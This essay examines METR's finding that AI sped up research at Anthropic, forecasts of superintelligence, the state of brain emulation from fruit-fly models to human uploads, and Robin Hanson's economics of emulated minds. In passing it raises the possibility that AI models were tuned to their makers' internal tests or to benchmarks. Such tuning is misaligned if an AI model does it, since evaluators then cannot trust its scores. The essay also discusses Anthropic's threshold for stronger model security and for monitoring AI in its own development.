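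METR's staff would remain uncertain even with the full evidence. They disagreed among themselves and found that much of what they saw allowed several plausible readings, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report's summary. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, such as coding problems with a known answer, and messier work may not have sped up as much. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. On the other hand, the index has sometimes risen more slowly than the real effects of AI. For example, the rise in scores on mathematics tests has not sped up much, although AI has begun to solve the field's most famous open problems.

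Toby Ord reads the public scores differently. Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and a larger run usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Without that jump, Ord gets a speed-up of about 1.4 times, equivalent to about seventeen months of progress at the old rate in a year. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had raised a similar possibility, adding that Anthropic might optimise its models more heavily for its internal tests.

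The models that came after Mythos Preview offer a partial test of whether it was a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. If it was, adding them should have lowered the estimate, but the estimate rose from 1.7 to 1.9. This isn't conclusive, because the later models may also come from larger training runs. Another reply, from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, is that the scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion and are only the part that Anthropic left in. That may well be true, but outsiders can't check it.

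Anthropic's acceleration also looks smaller when its models are compared with those of other companies. METR suggests Anthropic may have been catching up, or its rivals may have tuned their models more closely to the tests. If Anthropic was mainly catching up, part of the speed-up should disappear once it leads, so the comparison is worth repeating in a year. Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced.

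I think it's fairly secure that AI research at Anthropic got faster, but not by how much. Ord's estimate of 1.4 is within METR's own range, and almost every version of the analysis METR tried gave an answer near 2.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Whether the speedup was slightly under or over a factor of two mattered because Anthropic had promised to take specific precautions by the time AI sped up its research enough to produce two years of progress in one. It would make its models harder to steal and monitor everything AI did in its own development work. In its August risk report, the company said that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private data.

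The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, so whether a precaution that depends on it takes effect is a matter of luck. METR also thought that the public version of the August report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic has since stated, in a filing to go public, that it has crossed the threshold. It said it was evaluating the implications.

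In this case an outside group, METR, noticed the acceleration within months, with Anthropic's help. But Anthropic chose to invite METR, and its study covers only one company.

### How the forecasts moved

METR's report changed some well-informed people's minds. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. He now says he was seriously wrong and that the report greatly raised his estimate of the chance of superintelligence within one to two years. Shlegeris puts the chance that a company builds superintelligence within the next year at about one in three.

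The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has moved its forecast dates both earlier and later. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR built a simpler version of the group's model, which appears in METR's *Notes*. AI researchers have given later dates in surveys, including one from 2022 and the 2023 survey in the RAND review.

| Forecast by | Made in | Milestone | Date |
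|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 2025 | Superintelligence | 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | December 2025 | Superintelligence | 2034 |
| Kwa | February 2026 | AI does 99% of AI research and development | About 2032 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |
| AI researchers | 2022 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2060 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
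| AI researchers | 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

A superhuman AI researcher would come before superintelligence, by months or years depending on the speed of the takeoff, so the AI Futures Project has not simply returned to its first forecast. Kwa's date and the project's December date come from closely related models, so Kwa's does not independently confirm the project's. The project's dates, like those in the surveys, have moved so much that its forecast of any particular year deserves little weight.

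The surveys give medians, so the 2023 researchers thought it slightly more likely than not that machines would outperform people at every task before 2050. A year earlier they had thought it less likely than not. Even in 2023, they put the chance of full automation of labour before 2050 below one half. They answered before AI agents could work for hours without help, and before anyone had measured a speed-up like Anthropic's, so AI researchers would probably give earlier dates now. But the forecasters who have revised their dates fastest since then mostly work on the risks of advanced AI, and many of them already expected advanced AI soon. A new survey of the wider field would be more informative than another revision from the same few people.

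The disagreement matters less than it seems for whether a singularity happens by mid-century. If a forecaster predicts 2032 and is fifteen years too early, it still happens in 2047.

For *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), METR also asked experts and forecasters with outstanding records how likely progress was to become more than three times as fast if AI matched the top human researchers by 2027. Anthropic has since reached about twice its old pace with AI that is still well short of the top researchers, so part of the acceleration has come earlier than in that scenario.

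### Naam's estimate of the feedback loop

Naam published his essay in September 2026, some weeks before METR's report. He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI and expects that it will eventually do so without people. But he calculates that this feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger than it is now to sustain itself, let alone run away.

On a simple scale where a loop that just sustains itself has a strength of 1, today's loop is between 0.1 and 0.2. Each improvement in AI then leads to another a tenth to a fifth as large, which leads to a still smaller one, and so on. Together, these later improvements add only 11 to 25% to the first. At a strength of 1, each improvement would lead to another of the same size, and above 1, to a larger one.

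Naam's most concrete evidence comes from OpenAI. On research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the company's models succeeded without human help 86% of the time. The longest tasks on which they succeeded 80% of the time took a person about 15 minutes, and July's results were no better than the average for the year so far. On METR's coding tests, Mythos Preview succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take people three hours. Naam admits that the two kinds of task differ, but a gap that large is a good reason not to treat test scores as a measure of research ability. He also cites a chart from Anthropic in which AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of research and development tasks but completes none autonomously.

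According to a summary by Noahpinion, the blog that published the essay, he also argued that there was no sign of AI progress speeding up. METR's findings contradict this for Anthropic. The argument was already doubtful in April, when Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to past results and tested how well each predicted data left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of its four measures. Epoch AI attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, so its result shows that progress can speed up for reasons other than AI doing research.

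The argument from short tasks is also somewhat weaker now. OpenAI's data suggest that AI can't yet carry out a long research project alone, and METR agrees. But Anthropic apparently got most of its speed-up from AI that people direct and correct, so AI doesn't need to work alone for weeks before it speeds up research a lot.

This evidence doesn't settle whether the loop can sustain itself. METR measured how fast Anthropic is moving, while Naam's estimate concerns whether that speed leads to further acceleration. A better assistant could double the pace of research once without meeting the condition for runaway growth in the models above. METR's main result is a line that steepens once, in October 2025, which is equally consistent with a one-off gain and the start of runaway growth.

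Anthropic was also buying more computing power throughout the period. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause of the acceleration, but a self-sustaining loop would have to work without even the ordinary growth. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that AI progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of progress costs more than the last and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. One would expect this pattern from a loop that is strong but not self-sustaining. Naam added in October that large teams of AI agents working in parallel achieve less than many people believe.

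METR also has some evidence against Naam's estimate. It saw no strong diminishing returns and noted signs that some growth rates had recently risen further. If Anthropic's pace rose from twice the old rate to four times over the next year, with computing power and staff growing no faster than before, Naam's estimate would be very hard to defend. If it stayed near twice, he would look right about the loop, though he would still have underestimated how much AI can help with research as an assistant. Naam wrote that he could be wrong and that the field needs better data.

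A singularity by mid-century might not require a self-sustaining loop. If AI progress continued at 1.9 times its pace in 2024 and 2025, without speeding up further, the years to 2050 would bring roughly 45 years of progress at the old pace. Companies would have to keep increasing their computing power until then, which may become too expensive. Noah Smith, who writes Noahpinion and is undecided about an intelligence explosion, expects the AI of 2040 to look godlike with or without one.

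## The simulated fruit fly and the distance to a human upload

AI research has sped up, but researchers in mind uploading are still working on the fruit fly, whose brain is about the size of a poppy seed. In 2024 neuroscientists finished a map of a whole adult fly brain, and in March 2026 a start-up incorrectly announced that it had uploaded a fly. Its model lacked most of what a human upload would need.

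*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which only has to match a brain's outputs, from an emulation, which has to produce them through the same internal causes. An upload has to be an emulation. A language model trained on somebody's diary could imitate the writer's style, but if it were asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would find the memory or report that it was missing.

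### Mapping the brain

To map a brain, researchers fix it with chemicals, stain it and cut it into extremely thin slices, which destroys it. They photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes.

*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) presents the connectome of one female fly. It contains 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses, the contacts through which neurons pass signals to each other. Correcting the software's tracing of the neurons took about 33 person-years. The tracing is now very accurate, but the list of connections is less complete. Software found about 130 million synapses, and for more than half of them nobody has yet linked the receiving side to a known neuron. Strong connections consist of many synapses, so they usually show up even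 when some of those synapses are missing from the list.

The images show which neurons connect and through how many synapses. They don't directly show which chemical each neuron releases, so software predicts this from the synapses' appearance. The team also assumed that each neuron releases only one, although some fly neurons are known to release more. The connectome leaves out electrical synapses because the images aren't sharp enough to identify them.

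### Turning the map into a running model

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, made the connectome run with one of the simplest models of a neuron:

T dv/dt = g − (v − v₀)

Here v is the neuron's voltage, v₀ is its resting voltage of −52 millivolts, g is the input from other neurons, and T is 20 milliseconds. Without input, the voltage drifts back to its resting level. If it reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. Each time a neuron fires, it adds 0.275 millivolts to g in the receiving neuron for every synapse between the two, or subtracts that amount if the firing neuron is inhibitory.

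Shiu and colleagues adjusted only one number, the 0.275. They took the other electrical values from earlier research and gave every neuron the same ones, whatever its size or shape. It is surprising that such a crude model works at all. When they switched on the neurons that taste sugar, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis (its feeding tube) fired in every simulation. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only 1 of 100.

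They also tested the model on living flies, using light to switch on one type of neuron at a time. The model predicted that 11 of 106 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 of them did. It predicted no effect for the other 95, but 4 of those also made the fly extend its proboscis. Across all the experiments, 91% of 164 predictions were right. Many of these predictions were easy, since guessing "no effect" for all 106 types would have been right 87% of the time. Excluding that experiment, the model's accuracy was 84%. One result from the grooming experiments was more impressive. The model predicted that one group of touch neurons would barely activate a neuron they connect to directly through 78 synapses, and recordings from flies confirmed it.

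But the model covers very little of what a fly does. All its neurons are silent until somebody activates a few of them, and even strong sugar stimulation activates only 455 of 127,400. Without baseline activity, inhibitory neurons have nothing to suppress, which may be why the model got one such type wrong.

Neuroscientists still disagree about how much of a brain's function they can infer from its structure. In The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*, Sebastian Seung, a leader of the fly project, describes models like these as the beginning of an entirely new field. The models show that wiring reveals a good deal about simple reactions, but an upload would also have to reproduce everything else the brain does.

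### A body for the virtual fly

Eon Systems, the start-up where Shiu now works, gave his model a virtual body. The company's video shows a fly walking towards food, stopping to clean itself and eating, while dots representing neurons flicker beside it. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years and eventually a human one.

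Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest than the company's announcement. Events in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activate the matching sensory neurons in the brain model. The model runs for 15 milliseconds, and then software reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands to the body. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses, and the cycle repeats.

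Engineers supplied most of what makes the simulated fly look alive. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from the brain, and Eon used only a handful. Its staff chose by hand how strongly each one affects the body, for example how much it changes the turning speed. These neurons send something like "walk" or "turn left" to separate controllers, which move the legs and which engineers had trained to imitate real flies. The video also shows activity in the visual system, but Eon calls this "decorative" because it hardly affects what the fly does.

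Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that a real fly turns such commands into leg movements with about 15,000 neurons in its nerve cord, the equivalent of a spinal cord, and that Eon simulated none of them. A short script that made the body groom when dusty, feed on sugar and otherwise walk would have produced much the same video, so the video can't show whether the brain model is doing anything meaningful.

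In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed that lifelike movement proves little. They connected the 302 neurons of a worm to a virtual fly body and trained a separate network to turn the worm's signals into leg movements. The virtual body walked like a fly, although worms have no legs. The walking came entirely from the training, and a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's. Eon's model has a better biological basis, because experiments on living flies link the neurons it uses to turning, grooming and feeding. But it needs a stricter test than realistic movement, such as predicting what a real fly will do after researchers disable a particular neuron.

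### What the fly models still lack

Part of Eon's problem was that the 2024 connectome stops at the neck. *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, 2026) describes a newer map, published on 3 September, that includes the nerve cord. It contains about 166,700 neurons, and the brain and nerve cord come from the same animal, with the neck intact. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025), which describes an earlier version of the map, reports that seven microscopes ran for 13 months and that corrections took 44 person-years. Even so, the team identified the neurons on both sides of only 40% of the synaptic connections.

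Within days, people were using the map to play video games. Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly’s Brain* (2026) describes one developer who was training it to play Doom and another whose Mario kept bumping into walls. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, replied that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find did not cover the whole path from sensing to movement. The developer of the fly that played Beat Saber, a rhythm game, admitted that it had learned a single track and made little use of visual input. Other developers had trained flexible software on top of the connectome, so the connectome itself contributed little to the results.

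Mineault also argues that a connectome contains only some of the information a simulation needs. It shows how many synapses connect two neurons but not how strong each synapse is, how long a signal takes to cross it, or how the receiving neuron responds. Two connections with 20 synapses each look the same on the map, even if one carries far more current than the other.

The models also leave out most chemical signals. Hormones and similar substances change how whole groups of neurons respond, so a hungry fly and a full one can react differently to the same drop of sugar. Shiu's model wrongly predicted that a neuron type called Usnea was unimportant for feeding. When the team blocked a gene that cells need to make signalling molecules called neuropeptides, flies reacted as if those neurons had been switched off. Usnea therefore probably relies on neuropeptides, which the model doesn't include.

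Learning is largely missing too. In a living brain, experience strengthens some synapses and weakens others, but in Shiu's model they never change. The Doom player's developer tried to add learning by stimulating two dopamine neurons whenever the character got hurt, but a rule invented for a game may have little to do with how flies learn.

These gaps would matter even more in a human upload. Mineault notes that fly brains are very similar to one another and that their wiring determines much of what they do, whereas the mammalian cortex depends more on learning. Even among flies, the connections vary most in a region that stores memories of smells. The differences between people probably depend heavily on synapse strengths and other details that today's maps don't record.

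### The shortage of recordings

Researchers could work out many of the missing values by recording neurons in a living brain and adjusting the model until it behaves the same way. But nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, the threshold Zanichelli and colleagues set for a whole-brain recording. The best recordings cover about 80% of a young zebrafish's brain, half of the worm's neurons, and a million neurons in the mouse, roughly 1% of its brain. Most recordings last minutes or hours and sample too slowly to catch every signal.

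The worm *C. elegans* shows why a map isn't enough. It has only about 300 neurons, and scientists published its connectome in 1986, but no one has a convincing emulation of it. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons, a physician who led the 2025 report, blames the shortage of data. The worm twists so quickly as it crawls that researchers can record less than a third of its neurons while it moves freely. Schons finds zebrafish more promising. One team recorded 70,000 neurons in a single young fish and then scanned the same brain, at a cost of more than $10 million since 2019. According to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*, the scientists who mapped the male fly also plan to work next on young zebrafish and adults of a tiny related species.

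The human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Measuring each one 200 times a second would require about 17 trillion measurements a second. The best methods now record a million neurons 20 times a second, so they would have to improve about 860,000-fold. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary of the report, estimates that the ability to collect such data has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. The improvement would take 85 years at that pace, or 50 years at the faster pace since 2008 (a hundredfold in 17 years).

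Physical limits may stop the trend long before that. Electrodes damage the tissue they pass through, and light can't reach neurons deep in a large brain. Optical methods also require genetically altered neurons. Anyone who wants to emulate a human brain will therefore have to infer most of its activity from the structure and chemistry of dead tissue. Researchers hope to learn how to do this in small animals, where they can measure both structure and activity, and then apply the method to people. Schons considers the approach speculative.

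### What a human map would cost

The first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and recent projects on small animals cost about $100 per neuron. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* predicts about $1 by 2030. The table multiplies each price by the 86 billion neurons in a human brain.

| Cost per neuron | Where the figure comes from | Cost of a human map |
|---|---|---|
| $16,500 | First worm connectome, 1986 | $1,400 trillion |
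| $1,000 | Current cost of correcting a rodent neuron | $86 trillion |
| $100 | Recent projects on small animals | $8.6 trillion |
| $1 | Projection for 2030 | $86 billion |
| $0.01 | Price needed for a budget of about $1 billion | $860 million |

Even at a dollar per neuron, the map alone would cost $86 billion, just within the summary's $100 billion threshold for a human map. Its threshold for a mouse map is $1 billion, or about $14 for each of 70 million neurons.

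A price of $1 per neuron is optimistic. The cost halved about every five years between 1986 and 2024, and at that rate it would reach $1 in the late 2050s. A low cost per fly neuron also doesn't imply a low cost per human neuron, because mammalian neurons are much larger and have many more branches. It takes 20 to 30 minutes to check a fly neuron and 40 hours or more to check a mouse neuron.

The cost of brain mapping could fall faster because software is taking over the checking. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that human corrections to a map of a mouse brain would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Google has since released a tracing program that cuts this work about 80-fold. Other researchers expand the tissue to twenty times its normal size so that ordinary light microscopes can image it, or give each neuron its own combination of coloured labels. Schons thinks these methods could produce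 a mouse map in five years for about $100 million.

Schons's figures for humans are harder to reconcile. He estimates by simple extrapolation that the first human map would cost about $100 billion, but he expects the first human emulation, which includes a map, to cost only tens of billions. Both figures can be right only if prices keep falling into the 2040s.

Storing the images would also be a large project. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of a mouse brain would take up about one exabyte (a billion gigabytes), and those of a human brain 2,000 to 2,800 exabytes. The best compression methods shrink such data up to 128-fold, which would still leave 16 to 22 exabytes for a human brain. The largest piece of human brain imaged in this detail so far is about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. It contains around 16,000 neurons, and researchers have fully checked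 104 of them.

### Computing power and arrival dates

Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the stages of brain emulation in a 2008 roadmap: scan a brain, turn the scan into a model, and run the model with a body and surroundings. The computing power required depends on how much detail matters. They estimated that emulating a human brain would take about 10^18 operations per second if every neuron can be a simple unit that fires or stays silent, as in Shiu's model, and about 10^22 if the model has to follow electrical activity through the many parts of each neuron. Modelling individual molecules would take far more.

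Schons estimates that the simplest kind of human model needs about 20,000 of today's AI chips and about 10^19 operations per second, which is reasonably close to the roadmap's lower figure. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 chips. The simulation ran at 1/120 of real speed, so five minutes of brain time took about ten hours. The researchers based the wiring on a scan of one author's brain, but the scan was far too coarse to show individual neurons, so they had to guess the connections. The project shows that computers can handle a network of this size, but the simulation was far from an upload of the author's brain.

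Participants in the roadmap's workshop thought an emulation would probably need the more detailed kind of model, which would take about a thousand times more computing power than Schons's estimate. If they were right, a lack of computing power could still cause a long delay.

*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) uses these uncertainties to estimate when an emulation will arrive. It simulates 100,000 scenarios, each with randomly chosen values for how detailed the emulation must be, how much a project can spend on computing, how fast computing gets cheaper, and how long the scanning and neuroscience take. An emulation arrives when the slowest part is ready. Among the successful scenarios, a quarter produce one before 2053, half before 2064 and three-quarters before 2080. The 2064 median comes from this paper, not from the roadmap. Earlier versions used older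 data on computing, which give a median of 2059.

Both medians leave out the scenarios in which computers never become powerful enough. With the newer data, such scenarios make up 20% of the total, so only 40% of all scenarios produce an emulation before 2064, and fewer than 20% produce one before 2050. With the older data, 51% of all scenarios fail and only about a quarter succeed before 2059. Sandberg also assumed that neuroscientists can solve their part of the problem, and he warned that many of the inputs were his own guesses.

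The model probably also underestimates how hard it is to get the data. Computing is the last obstacle in 56% of its scenarios, but according to the 2025 report, data is the main barrier. Sandberg put no limit on the cost of scanning, so an $86 billion map would not delay emulation in his model. If data or neuroscience comes last, emulation could arrive with little warning, and computers might by then be cheap enough to run many copies at once.

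Schons expects an accurate model of a fly or young fish within three to eight years, if somebody spends about $100 million on it. A mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one in the late 2040s. He says the human emulation could be delayed by 20 to 50 years, which would put it between the late 2060s and the late 2090s.

Even the late 2040s would be too early for an upload. Schons expects the first human emulation to combine data from many people, so it would behave like a person without being anyone in particular. Uploading a chosen person means capturing that person's own memories and character, which he considers even more speculative. On this evidence, an upload by 2050 is very unlikely without a great deal of help from AI. One by 2076 is possible, but I think it's less likely than not.

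### How far AI could shorten the path

Superhuman AI would help most with tracing neurons and building models. If human neurons took as long to check as mouse neurons, checking all of them by hand would take about 1.7 billion working years, and working 80 times faster would still leave more than 20 million. A human map is therefore feasible only if software does almost all of this work. Today's programs already do much of it, so AI could plausibly do the rest well before mid-century.

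AI might also discover which biological details matter and how to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure. This is the least certain part of the project, and the part where greater intelligence could save the most time. But AI would need experiments on living brains to check its theories. Even if researchers ran more of these experiments in parallel, an experiment in which an animal needs a month to learn something would still take at least a month.

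Laboratory work sets other limits, because chemicals take time to soak into tissue and microscopes take time to image it. The Wellcome Trust's plan for a mouse brain required 20 electron microscopes for five years. A human brain is about 3,000 times larger, so imaging one with the same machines would take 300,000 microscope-years, or ten years with 30,000 microscopes. AI could design faster microscopes, and robots could run them day and night, but someone would first have to build them. Schons expects enormous gains at some steps but doubts that they will multiply across dozens of steps that depend on one another.

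As in AI research, the steps that AI cannot speed up set a minimum time for the whole project. Nobody knows how long that minimum is, and AI could lower it if it found a way to complete the project with far less laboratory work.

Chalmers's idea of reconstructing people from their writings and recordings would not require a brain scan. But many different brains could have produced the same records, so the result would probably be an excellent simulation of the person, not an upload. It might convince the person's friends even if many of its childhood memories were false.

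Superhuman AI therefore looks likely to arrive before uploads, perhaps by decades. That weakens the hope that the first superhuman minds will be uploads that start with human values. Schons took up brain emulation mainly because he thought it could make AI safer, but he is less sure now that AI is developing so fast. Anyone who hopes to keep up with superhuman AI by uploading will probably have to live alongside it for years first and trust it with much of the work.

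## Hanson's economy of emulated minds

Superhuman AI will probably arrive before uploads, but the economist Robin Hanson has spent decades working out what would happen if uploads came first. His scenario does not require any machine to be smarter than a person. Uploads would think much as people do, but factories could make them as fast as they make computers, and he argues that this alone would transform the economy within a few years.

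### How copying lowers wages

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) starts from the possibility that AI is extremely hard to design. Programmers can move software to a new kind of computer without understanding what it does, as long as they know the language it is written in. Similarly, engineers who knew how each small part of a brain responds could run the whole brain on a computer without knowing how it thinks.

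His main example is an uploaded contract lawyer. An investor offers to pay for a copy of her. The copy would start with no possessions, no job and a loan to repay for its hardware, but it would already know contract law and could start work at once. If she thinks the copy would find its life worth living, she may well agree, and the same reasoning applies to the next copy. If lawyers earn $100 an hour and a copy costs $10 an hour to run, new copies can earn more than they cost until the wage falls close to $10. Only a few uploads have to agree to be copied for this to happen. Most other lawyers then lose their jobs, and copies of the same lawyer make up a large share of those still working.

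Hanson expected selection to push wages down further. Investors would lend to capable people who value life even when it is hard, because they are the most likely to repay. Uploads who disliked being copied would become a tiny minority, and uploads who copied themselves recklessly would run out of money. Human values normally evolve too slowly to matter in such a forecast, but selection would work faster on uploads because a copy inherits its original's values almost perfectly and needs no childhood.

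In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) extends this outline to a whole society of emulations, which he calls "ems". Once about 1,000 scanned people compete for jobs, he expects almost all wages to fall to within a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware. Most of the pay goes to copies of the 1,000 most productive people. A typical em runs a thousand times as fast as a human brain, so it lives through nearly three years in a calendar day, and it may work 12 hours of each day it experiences. Short-lived copies do most of the work. They start at the beginning of a working day and end or retire when it finishes, which cuts costs by a factor of two or three.

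A blog review, also called *The Age of Em* (2016), raises the question of whether wages would be 50% above subsistence or only 1%. Uploads could save, take time off or turn down a bad job with a 50% margin, but could do almost none of this with 1%.

### Why growth would speed up

In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), Hanson explained why he expects labour to be the key to faster growth. Farming, mining, energy and transport each make up only a small part of a rich economy, so even a huge improvement in one of them barely changes total growth, whereas wages make up about two-thirds of income. A factory can build machines quickly, but people take around twenty years to raise and train. If factories could build workers too, labour and machinery could grow together, and the workers would get cheaper as computers did.

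He also drew on his history of growth eras. Farming populations grew about 250 times as fast as hunting ones, and the world economy now doubles about every 15 years, roughly 60 times as fast as in the farming era. He wrote that if the next transition brings a similar jump, the economy will soon take between a week and a month to double.

That doesn't follow from his figures. Fifteen years divided by 60 is three months, and divided by 250 it is about three weeks. The shorter times may come from *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998), which fitted two models to two million years of data. In his preferred model, the industrial economy is still speeding up and will eventually double every 6.3 years. The other model adds an earlier stage of slower industrial growth, after which the economy had already settled at a doubling every 15 years.

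| Basis of the forecast | Doubling time now or soon | Past speed-ups | Next doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 article | 15 years | 60 to 250 times | 3 months to 3 weeks |
| Preferred model | 6.3 years | 144 to 246 times | 16 to 9 days |
| Other model | 15 years | 4 to 270 times | 4 years to 3 weeks |

The two models fit the past about equally well, with average errors of 1.7% and 1.8%, but only one of them rules out a doubling time of years. When Hanson fitted both to data up to 1900, the preferred model forecast that output would grow 22-fold in the twentieth century and the other forecast 35-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold. The preferred model also overestimates recent growth. It implies that output should have been doubling every 12 or 13 years by 2020, but in the 2010s the world economy was growing at a rate that doubles it about every 20 years.

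The date of the next transition is even less certain. Hanson counted nine doublings in the hunting era, seven in the farming era and ten so far under industry, which would make a transition overdue. Animal brains doubled in size 16 times before humans appeared. He expects the transition around 2075 if industry lasts for as many doublings, which is just inside a fifty-year window. But six more doublings at 15 years each would take until 2098, so his date requires growth to speed up beforehand. The growth of animal brains also has no clear bearing on how long an economic era lasts.

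Hanson's data are also thin, with only two population estimates for everything before 10,000 BC. The discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity* includes a warning that such data are so bad that sophisticated mathematics may be no better than verbal argument. Hanson has since become slightly more cautious. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes his later forecast of doublings "every few months or faster", which fits the corrected arithmetic.

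His other estimate comes from manufacturing. A 3D printer can make about half of its own parts in three days, and if the rest took ten times as long, it could reproduce itself in five weeks. In a review of the book for Econlib (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan answered that hundreds of bottlenecks would get in the way, from zoning rules to scarce natural resources. He would be amazed if uploads even doubled the world's growth rate.

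Caplan is right about the printer, because it needs refined materials, chips and electricity from suppliers who may be much slower. But his guess seems too low if uploads could do nearly all work, because the supply of workers would no longer depend on births and schooling. An economy that doubled every two or three years would be growing about six times as fast as today's. That is far slower than Hanson's forecast but probably fast enough to count as a singularity.

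### Owners and people without capital

In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson said that all humans would soon have to retire, but that collectively they would be rich and get richer fast. Humans own nearly everything at the start, and he expects their investments to grow about as fast as the economy. If the economy doubled every three months, a $10,000 investment would grow to $160,000 in a year and $2.56 million in two. Humans' share of total wealth would still fall as uploads came to own more of it.

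Someone who starts with nothing still has nothing after two years, and can no longer earn a wage. Hanson recognised this problem in 1994, when he advised people to spread their investments and sell shares of their future wages. This works only for people who act early, since nobody would buy a share of a nurse's wages after uploads had taken over nursing. He thinks the transition could take just five years, so he wants everyone to have assets or insurance before it begins.

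Governments could instead tax uploads and pay the people who lose their jobs. Hanson prefers this to a ban because total wealth would still grow faster than it would without uploads. But he pointed out the odd result that, if you count individual minds, the tax would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich. He also doubted that politicians would identify the losers and compensate them. I think this is the weakest part of his case that humans would do well. His economics shows there would be enough wealth for everyone, but the distribution depends on laws that don't exist yet.

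### Whether life is good for the copies

Hanson thinks most uploads would be glad to exist. They would be poor, earning little more than their running costs, but they would never be hungry, ill or dirty, and would spend their free time in beautiful virtual surroundings. He adds that nearly all animals and most humans before the industrial era lived close to subsistence. Caplan replied that no parent would be comforted to hear that their child would share the fate of almost every animal that ever lived.

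Selection makes the uploads' opinions of their own lives hard to interpret. If investors copy only people who enjoy this kind of life, nearly every upload could honestly say that its life was worth living. Those reports would be evidence that the uploads' lives are good, but they would leave out people who would have hated such a life, because those people are never copied. A worker who is glad to be alive might also be much better off with higher pay and shorter hours.

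Deleting copies is a harder problem. The original agrees in the morning that a copy will do one task and then end, and the copy remembers agreeing. Hanson compares the copy's end to forgetting what happened at a party after drinking too much. The comparison is fair on a psychological theory of survival, because only a few hours of memory are lost. But if survival requires a continuous stream of consciousness, the copy dies, and the economy depends on an enormous number of deaths every day. A society that deleted copies on this scale would be relying on the psychological theory, which is disputed.

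Employers could avoid deleting short-lived copies, at little cost, by letting them retire at a much slower speed. Hanson estimates that the cost of running an upload is roughly proportional to its speed, so one that slowed from a thousand times human speed to a thousandth of human speed would cost a millionth as much. A calendar year would then feel to the copy like about nine hours, so it would get a long retirement only if the society around it lasted for centuries.

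Caplan objects that owners could force uploads to work by threatening them with pain or death. He argues that slaves, unlike free workers, can't quit, and that fear was a powerful motive even for Stalin's nuclear scientists. Hanson replied in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* that he had found no research suggesting that tortured slaves are the most productive workers in modern jobs. He also argued that slavery would bring little profit when free uploads already work for almost nothing.

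Both replies help, but neither is enough. When wages are low, an owner saves nothing by not paying workers, but might still use fear to get more work out of them. Evidence about modern jobs comes mostly from people who are free to leave. Hanson himself warned in 1994 that thieves could make millions of illicit copies of an upload and torture them into working in secret, and that torture would leave no physical trace. Uploads could therefore suffer terribly even if most employers treated them well.

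### Peace between fast and slow minds

Hanson doesn't expect uploads to seize human property. He writes that short people could conspire to murder tall people in their sleep but don't, because the two groups work together, marry each other and depend on the same laws. Wars are more common between groups that live apart. He therefore recommends that uploads and humans share institutions and mix as much as possible. Retired uploads would be as vulnerable as retired humans, which would give working uploads a reason to protect both.

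A large difference in speed would probably end the friendships, though the shared laws might survive it. To an upload running a thousand times as fast as a human, one minute of human conversation lasts nearly 17 hours. Hanson also expects uploads to crowd into a few dense cities and leave the rest of the Earth to humans. On his own account of why wars happen, it is dangerous for the two groups to live in separate places and at such different speeds.

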